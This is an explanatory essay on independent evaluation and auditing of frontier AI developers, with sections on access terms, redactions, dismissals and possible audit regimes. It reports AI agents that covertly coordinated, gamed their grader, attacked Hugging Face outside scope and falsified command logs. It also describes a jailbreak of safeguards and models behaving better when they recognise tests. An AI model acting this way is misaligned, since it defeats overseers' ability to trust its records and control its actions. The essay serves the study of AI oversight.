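In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

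OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring program worked.

Some agents also falsified the record. In at least 96 transcripts, the agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Still, anyone who relies on a developer's logs now has to consider whether the model under investigation has tampered with them.

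The investigators had planned a two-day visit and began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could show how agents attacked, but not what share of them did, because it left out most of those that did not. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. These allowed the investigators to estimate, as they could not have done from the original visit, that over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack quickly joined in.

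Nobody could have read all 1,300 or so transcripts in the time available. If they averaged two million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 65 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and they made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

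The outside evaluators had no access to activations, and they could not even prompt the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments. The transcripts show agents writing that the attack was out of scope and joining it anyway. To find out whether they also held an unwritten belief, such as that Hugging Face's servers were part of the test, someone would have had to rerun the model and examine its activations.

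The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI asked for one more, on whether the benchmark had contributed. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board. The investigators could not investigate this. According to The Decoder, METR had asked in July for tools that would have helped, including permission to search training data for similar incidents and experiments that remove part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

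OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, although the investigators' private report contained over 100, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions.

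### Who decides what the public reads?

On 12 September Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step in his plan for slowing the industry. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, according to two people interviewed by Reuters for a report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

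Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by newcomers. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

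Even if both replies are accurate, they leave the main problem unsolved, because a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method teaches a model to conceal its mistakes. The developer can let the evaluator publish that conclusion but redact the method as confidential. The public learns that the model conceals mistakes, but other researchers can't check the explanation, and other developers don't learn which method to avoid.

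In an open letter, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The White House Accord that AI executives signed in late September did not settle how such evaluations should work.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep chains of thought readable. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

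The reasons for the firings are disputed. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was that he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

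Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once been given for work and that the IT department had never removed. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a staff memo, the company denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

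The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the details, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff could become more cautious with evaluators because they do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whether or not the dismissals were justified. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

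### METR's October proposal

METR published its own terms on 14 October, in a proposal to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA.

METR also wanted evaluators who experiment on unreleased models to have, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones notes that this includes training code and the company's simulation tools. METR envisaged a broad survey of misaligned behaviour to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do.

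Private interviews are perhaps the most important of these requests after the dismissals. An engineer who thinks a safety test is badly designed may tell an evaluator in private but not with a manager in the room. The request for training code matters most for oversight of model internals, because this code usually specifies how a model's layers fit together. A developer that wants to hide its architecture therefore can't show an evaluator all of its training code.

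### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It sorts evaluators into three tiers:

- **Lowest tier.** Evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Middle tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may criticise in public.
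- **Top tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is the only organisation in this tier.

METR's six-person team may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that both sides know beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. These terms come close to most of what METR had asked for and are clearly better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could redact anything non-public.

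Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The experience at OpenAI supports him, since three people there could not read the records of a single incident. But the METR team has far more than six days, and it can choose a few important questions rather than cover everything. A greater weakness in the comparison is that banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners.

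### What METR cannot do without the architecture

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each layer contains, and which parts take as input the vectors that other parts produce. Withholding the architecture rules out several kinds of interpretability research.

Circuit tracing is the clearest case because it follows influence along the connections between layers. Research like Cammarata's on individual neurons faces a similar obstacle, because someone with the weights but not the architecture would struggle to tell which weights belong to a given neuron.

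The architecture also determines how much a model can reason without writing anything down. METR's favourable judgement in June on monitoring models' reasoning rested partly on architectural information from developers. Without such information, the team at Anthropic would have to rely on the company to say whether a new model can feed vectors back through its layers, which would let it reason at length without producing text.

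Some work on internals, such as training a probe, would still be possible without the architecture. But accounts of the agreement mention internal tools only in general terms and do not specify whether METR may read or change activations.

The exclusion may also be narrower than it sounds. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, mentions only "certain" details of architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally intends to share architecture after an internal review if the stakes are high enough.

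Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, as METR does. To reduce the risk of leaks, the six work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This also makes it harder for METR to notice when two companies have the same problem. The fear of leaks is plausible, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

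### A conclusion without all of its evidence

METR's report of 5 November on the pace of AI development at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can learn without examining model internals, and how much a developer can remove. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. This work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

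METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The evidence included results from three unreleased models, which outsiders could not have tested through the public API.

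Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure deserves less weight than the benchmark scores because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. That was one of the reasons METR (2026) gave in May for criticising Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR also concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, so METR does publish unwelcome judgements about a company whose cooperation it needs.

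Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about.

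This is a good argument for withholding a recipe, but the redactions also removed some of the grounds for METR's conclusions. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk are also missing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could state its estimates, and that METR's own team disagreed on some points. An outside expert who doubts the conclusion therefore can't check the reasoning for mistakes. A second evaluator could help by reading the full version and publishing whether it agrees.

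### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary, but each evaluator has a defined task, and none has the general access that Altman's promise seemed to imply.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will test the claims that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, they will have access to selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. OpenAI's description of this access does not mention activations, though Apollo had argued in May that evaluators should get them by default when a model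 may recognise that it is being tested. Without activations, the test of the last claim could be especially weak, because text-based monitors will miss reasoning that the model never writes.

Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that the company penalised a model for suspicious-looking reasoning, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as training records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company considerable power over testimony that has left no written record.

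OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with an awkward concern would therefore have to reveal it to the company first, weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute partly about contact with evaluators. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

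METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, study the model's practice attempts and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes that this investigation is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. It is still an advance on the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. If METR finds the model cheating late in the run, it can look at earlier checkpoints to see when the cheating began.

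Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training. Both organizations plan about eight more weeks, with broader access, in early 2027. Neither Transluce's six weeks nor Apollo's four months had ended by early December, so their main findings are still to come.

Critics regard this as a retreat from September. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's task extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the evaluators'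 teams and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, answered that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The access goes well beyond prompts and answers, but it is still less than that of an ordinary employee, who can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission.

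### Goodfire and the training runs

Goodfire's assignment involves the closest study of model internals. Its interpretability researchers will use Goodfire's own software to analyse a model's internals while OpenAI trains it, looking for the causes of unwanted behaviour and ways to correct it. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

This could make OpenAI's models safer, because engineers can fix a fault found during training before thousands of people depend on the model. But helping a developer improve a model can make it harder to tell the public how safe the model is. Suppose Goodfire finds activations that appear whenever a model hides an error, and OpenAI adjusts the training until they disappear. The model may have stopped hiding errors, or it may now hide them in a way that this measurement misses. A later auditor would need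 a different test, preferably one that OpenAI had never used in training.

Goodfire could reduce the problem by keeping some of its measurements out of the training process and publishing the results at the end. Neither company has announced a commitment to do this. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and for now that seems a better description than "audit".

### Evaluators' ties to developers

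Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator in September and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide contrasts this with the evaluators' open letter, which argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose both the evaluation work and the partnership if it wrote a harsh report.

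The tie is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated view that outside evaluators of frontier models should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, the Accenture business doing the work, says that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic has given Accenture more limited access and publication rights than METR, so Accenture will have less that it could suppress or soften. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

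Goodfire's position is more ambiguous. OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, four times its valuation in February, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may still hesitate to embarrass a client that recently considered buying it.

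METR is much less exposed to this kind of pressure. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for evaluations. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But developers do give it free use of their models. At OpenAI, the three investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, or roughly $22,000 per person per day.

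METR could have afforded that bill, but it would have had more trouble replacing the other things OpenAI provided. OpenAI switched off the safety filters that kept stopping Sol from analysing the hacking transcripts, a step METR called crucial to its work. It also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money needs its permission for this kind of access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

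## Who should carry out audits of internals, and who should pay?

Anthropic has set four conditions for outside evaluators of frontier models, Infobae reports. Evaluators should have the expertise to notice when a test is failing, for example because the model is faking good behaviour. They should be financially and operationally independent of the developer, have enough access to learn how it trains and safeguards its models, and be free to publish. But an evaluator could meet all four conditions and still have no power to compel access that a developer refuses, or to hold back a model that looks dangerous. As of December 2026, no outside organisation that tests frontier models has either power in its own right.

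The table compares four kinds of body that could audit internals. Only the auditor hired by the developer fully exists today. The other columns describe bodies that a legislature could set up.

| | Auditor hired by the developer | Private auditor assigned by a public body | Government inspectorate | Research institute with a right of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A contract | A statute, and a licence that the public body can revoke | A statute | A statute |
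| Funding | The developer, or donors | A levy on developers | Taxes, or compulsory fees | A public grant or an endowment |
| Expertise | Specialists, often in one kind of risk | Specialists from several firms | Permanent staff on government pay | Researchers who choose their own questions |
| Power to compel access | None | Through the public body | Direct | A right that a regulator or court enforces |
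| Power to act on a finding | Can publish what the contract allows | Can give an adverse report, on which the public body acts | Can order a delay | Can publish and advise |

### An auditor hired by the developer

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats outside assessment as something a developer arranges when it would help. It says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, test the model by other methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum believes that internal teams know their models best and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work.

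This is a good argument when the auditor supplies expertise the developer lacks. A developer with no virologists gains by hiring some and has no reason to hinder them. But when the auditor is there to check the developer's claims, the developer is setting the conditions under which its own claims are checked.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR. It reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days would be even less adequate for studying internals. Circuit tracing took a few hours per prompt in 2025, so one researcher could have traced perhaps ten prompts in that time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators get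 such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Paying the auditor gives the developer even more power. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. Other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that this limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few companies. An audit firm whose revenue came equally from six developers would get about 17% from each, which would exceed a 15% limit for every client.

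Funding auditors through donations solves the payment problem but doesn't remove their personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. That would be true of government inspectors too, so the problem isn't specific to METR, and auditors have reason to disclose such ties under any arrangement.

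An auditor who is denied evidence can at least refuse to give a clean report. Financial auditors are supposed to say in their opinion when a company has withheld evidence without good reason, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same rule for AI. However, a developer that chooses its own auditor can hire a less demanding one next time.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* also has the most detailed plan for making audits stricter. Its contributors include staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could get more work if governments adopted the plan. The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from the lowest, where the auditor mostly takes the developer's word, to the highest, where the conclusion should hold even if the developer is trying to cheat.

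| Level | Main access | Time and rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Outputs, chains of thought and token scores from several versions of a model | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
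| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced visits | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

In January 2026 the plan recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. According to the plan, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

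According to the plan, one of the first audits to reach AAL-1 was METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR had to accept many of the answers in good faith. The team that METR placed at Anthropic in October 2026 can see much more, but it still could not carry out an AAL-3 audit, because the plan's definition of white-box access includes the architecture, which Anthropic withholds.

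Interpretability becomes more important at each of the first three levels. An AAL-2 auditor uses some access to internals to look for sandbagging. AAL-3 requires "comprehensive interpretability research on models". AAL-4 keeps that requirement without adding any new way to interpret the model, but it does add ways to catch a dishonest developer, such as checks that the chips ran the model the developer says they ran.

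Under the plan, auditors would eventually have to rule out deception by models as well as by people, but no current interpretability method can do this for models. An auditor at AAL-4, the top of the scale, could establish that the weights are genuine, the logs complete and the staff honest, and still not know whether the model has a hidden aim. An AAL-4 report should therefore also state how often the auditor's methods detect planted faults. Otherwise readers may assume that "very high assurance" about the company also applies to the model.

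Any such result also goes out of date, because a probe's measured error rates may no longer apply if the developer trains the model further after the audit. The plan proposes certificates that specify the model version and safeguards they cover, and that lapse or drop a level when either changes materially. It also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, as METR did in its four-company pilot.

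### Private auditors assigned by a public body

After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for the auditors of public companies and inspect their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a private nonprofit, so it could pay more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, have another auditor repeat their work and revoke accreditation. To make capture less likely, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint them.

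Accreditation alone would not change who chooses the auditor. American public companies still select and pay the accountants whom the PCAOB inspects, and its inspectors have repeatedly criticised audits for inattention to detail and box-ticking. The plan lists other possible payers: insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. It does not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it requires AAL-3 auditors to be paid by someone other than the developer.

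Some of the best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants in their study, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people re-measure some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

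The experiment supports combining assignment with independent payment, but it can't show how much each contributed. It also relied on someone being able to put a second instrument in the same chimney. An overseer of AI audits could have a second team repeat an analysis, or could give auditors a model with planted faults and count how many they find. Either check would expose lazy or dishonest auditors, but not a fault that everyone's methods miss.

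The money would be easy to raise. If an AAL-3 audit costs $5 million a year, auditing six developers would cost $30 million. A 0.1% levy on revenue would cover that if the six had combined annual revenue of $30 billion. The law should fix the rate so that the companies can't threaten the overseer's budget when they dislike a report.

Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for laws that would create "independent verification organizations" to check AI companies' work. In related proposals, a government sets a maximum level of risk, and private organisations find efficient ways to keep developers below it. Some proposals would also protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

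A licence sets a minimum standard, but licensed organisations might still compete for customers by being lenient. Something similar happened in banking, where American lenders can change their federal supervisor by changing their type of charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. Licensed verifiers for AI would be more trustworthy if the licensing body assigned them to customers.

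There may not be enough people to do these audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Only some of them work on interpretability. The plan's most practical answer is to train and accredit academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the skills and would benefit from the income.

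### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the closest things to government inspectorates for frontier AI. Both have technical staff and public funding, but neither can compel a developer to do anything.

AISI is the stronger of the two, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October budget promised AISI extra money and also gave £40 million to a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

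The limits of voluntary access became clear in April 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.5. The model was very good at hacking, so OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from misusing it. In six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI had no duty to wait for a second test, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards now worked.

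An audit's computing budget can also affect its findings. When AISI let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An institute that could afford only 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger. Whoever pays for an audit should therefore also pay for enough computing.

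CAISI works under agreements with developers, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement. Developers often give it models with weakened or no safeguards, but the announcement includes no promise of access to weights or activations.

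CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million a year for three years. A bill in Congress would raise it to $20 million, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told lawmakers at the hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

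AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though the annual budgets Mint gives imply closer to nine times the funding. Developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Some of CAISI's work is classified, so it may have found vulnerabilities that these documents don't mention.

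Both institutes are tiny compared with the companies they test. Amazon's $5 billion investment in Anthropic in April 2026 equalled 500 years of CAISI's budget and more than 50 years of AISI's. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first three months of that year. At that rate, its lobbying for the full year would cost more than half of CAISI's annual budget.

More money would not protect CAISI from politicians. The White House removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Independence from developers therefore does not guarantee that an institute can tell the public what it found.

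The US government has held models back by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and by delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI played only a peripheral part in these decisions. Transformer attributes the export controls to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The people who had tested the models could not stop a release themselves, and nothing required the decision-makers to listen to them. A law that created an inspectorate would need to connect the testing to the decision, for instance by requiring the government to publish the technical grounds for any delay.

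### A research institute with a right of access

A research institute could have a legal right to examine models but no power over their release. The US National Transportation Safety Board works in roughly this way. It can demand evidence after a plane crash and publish its conclusions, but it can't ground an aircraft. A separate regulator makes that decision, so the investigators don't have to weigh the consequences of a delay and can criticise the regulator too.

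The European Union's Digital Services Act is another precedent. It lets officially vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. The researchers propose the question, and a public authority decides whether the platform must provide the data. A similar rule for AI could let a university team run approved experiments on a closed model's activations.

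Such an institute would be well placed to compare developers, which is hard for METR's separate team at Anthropic. It could run one experiment on several companies' models and warn everyone about a shared fault.

A research institute would be less reliable for routine inspection. Researchers build careers on new results, and few would want to run the same probe on every minor update. They might also take a year to answer a question that a developer needs to settle in three weeks. The institute should therefore develop and check the methods that other auditors use, and leave release decisions to a body that works faster.

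### Bank examiners, accountants and nuclear inspectors

Like Anthropic, *Frontier AI Auditing* draws a comparison with resident bank examiners, and it adds one with the inspectors at nuclear plants. Nuclear operators cover most of the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and national banks fund the agency that examines them. But these fees are compulsory, and industry money is much less of a problem when the industry has no say in who gets it.

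Rotating inspectors is a common defence against capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the company does. The NRC has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. The lead partner on an American company's audit must step aside after five years, though the audit firm can stay. Rotation would be harder in AI, because an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would have to learn an unpublished design, while a nuclear inspector who changes plants usually finds a familiar type of reactor. The evaluator would also know a rival's secrets.

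Rotation does not reliably prevent deference either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and he found that its staff had deferred to them too much. In a worse case, American regulators let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on their behalf, and Boeing eventually certified 96% of the parts itself. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from management. This is a strong argument against letting a developer's staff run the auditor's experiments unless someone else can check the results.

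Inspectors on site can miss things too. The NRC had inspectors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but it learned from a tip in 1987 that operators there had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the plant to shut down, and the reactors stayed off for two years. An AI inspectorate would need a safe way for employees to report problems, and the power to act on those reports.

An agency with that power may not use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. An agency with the right to delay a model's release might similarly fail to use it, especially if each week of delay cost the developer a lot of money.

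All three comparisons break down because AI auditors lack comparable ways to measure what they are checking. Bank examiners can calculate a bank's capital, and nuclear inspectors can measure pressure and radiation. Accountants can ask a bank whether a company's money exists, which matters in cases like that of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion it had reported turned out to be missing. AI auditors cannot yet ask a third party to confirm what a model is trying to do. Copying the rules on payment and rotation would make them more honest, but it wouldn't help them work out what an activation means.

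The number of evaluators is a separate difficulty. Jacob Krell, the security executive who doubted that six people could audit a frontier laboratory, suggests in Global Security Mag judging Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. Bank examination is also a poor model for informing the public, because American examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

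### One warning sign, four kinds of auditor

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The developer has run 1,000 safety tests, and the model misbehaved in 22 of them (2.2%). A probe of the model's activations then suggests that it recognised 500 of these as tests. It misbehaved in only 2 of those 500 (0.4%), compared with 20 of the other 500 (4%). Its written reasoning never mentions a test.

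Something similar has happened in a real test. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered almost every question correctly. But according to OpenAI, its reasoning showed signs of awareness of an alignment test in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison samples. Apollo could see this by reading the reasoning text, whereas an auditor in the invented case needs the activations.

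The gap between 2 and 20 may arise because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or because the tests it recognised were easier. In the first case, real users could see almost twice as much misbehaviour as the overall score indicates. To find out which explanation is right, an auditor could rerun the same 500 tests with the signal suppressed, then again with a random direction of the same size suppressed instead. If misbehaviour rose from 2 cases to about 20 in the first rerun but stayed near 2 in the second, the original score would be misleading.

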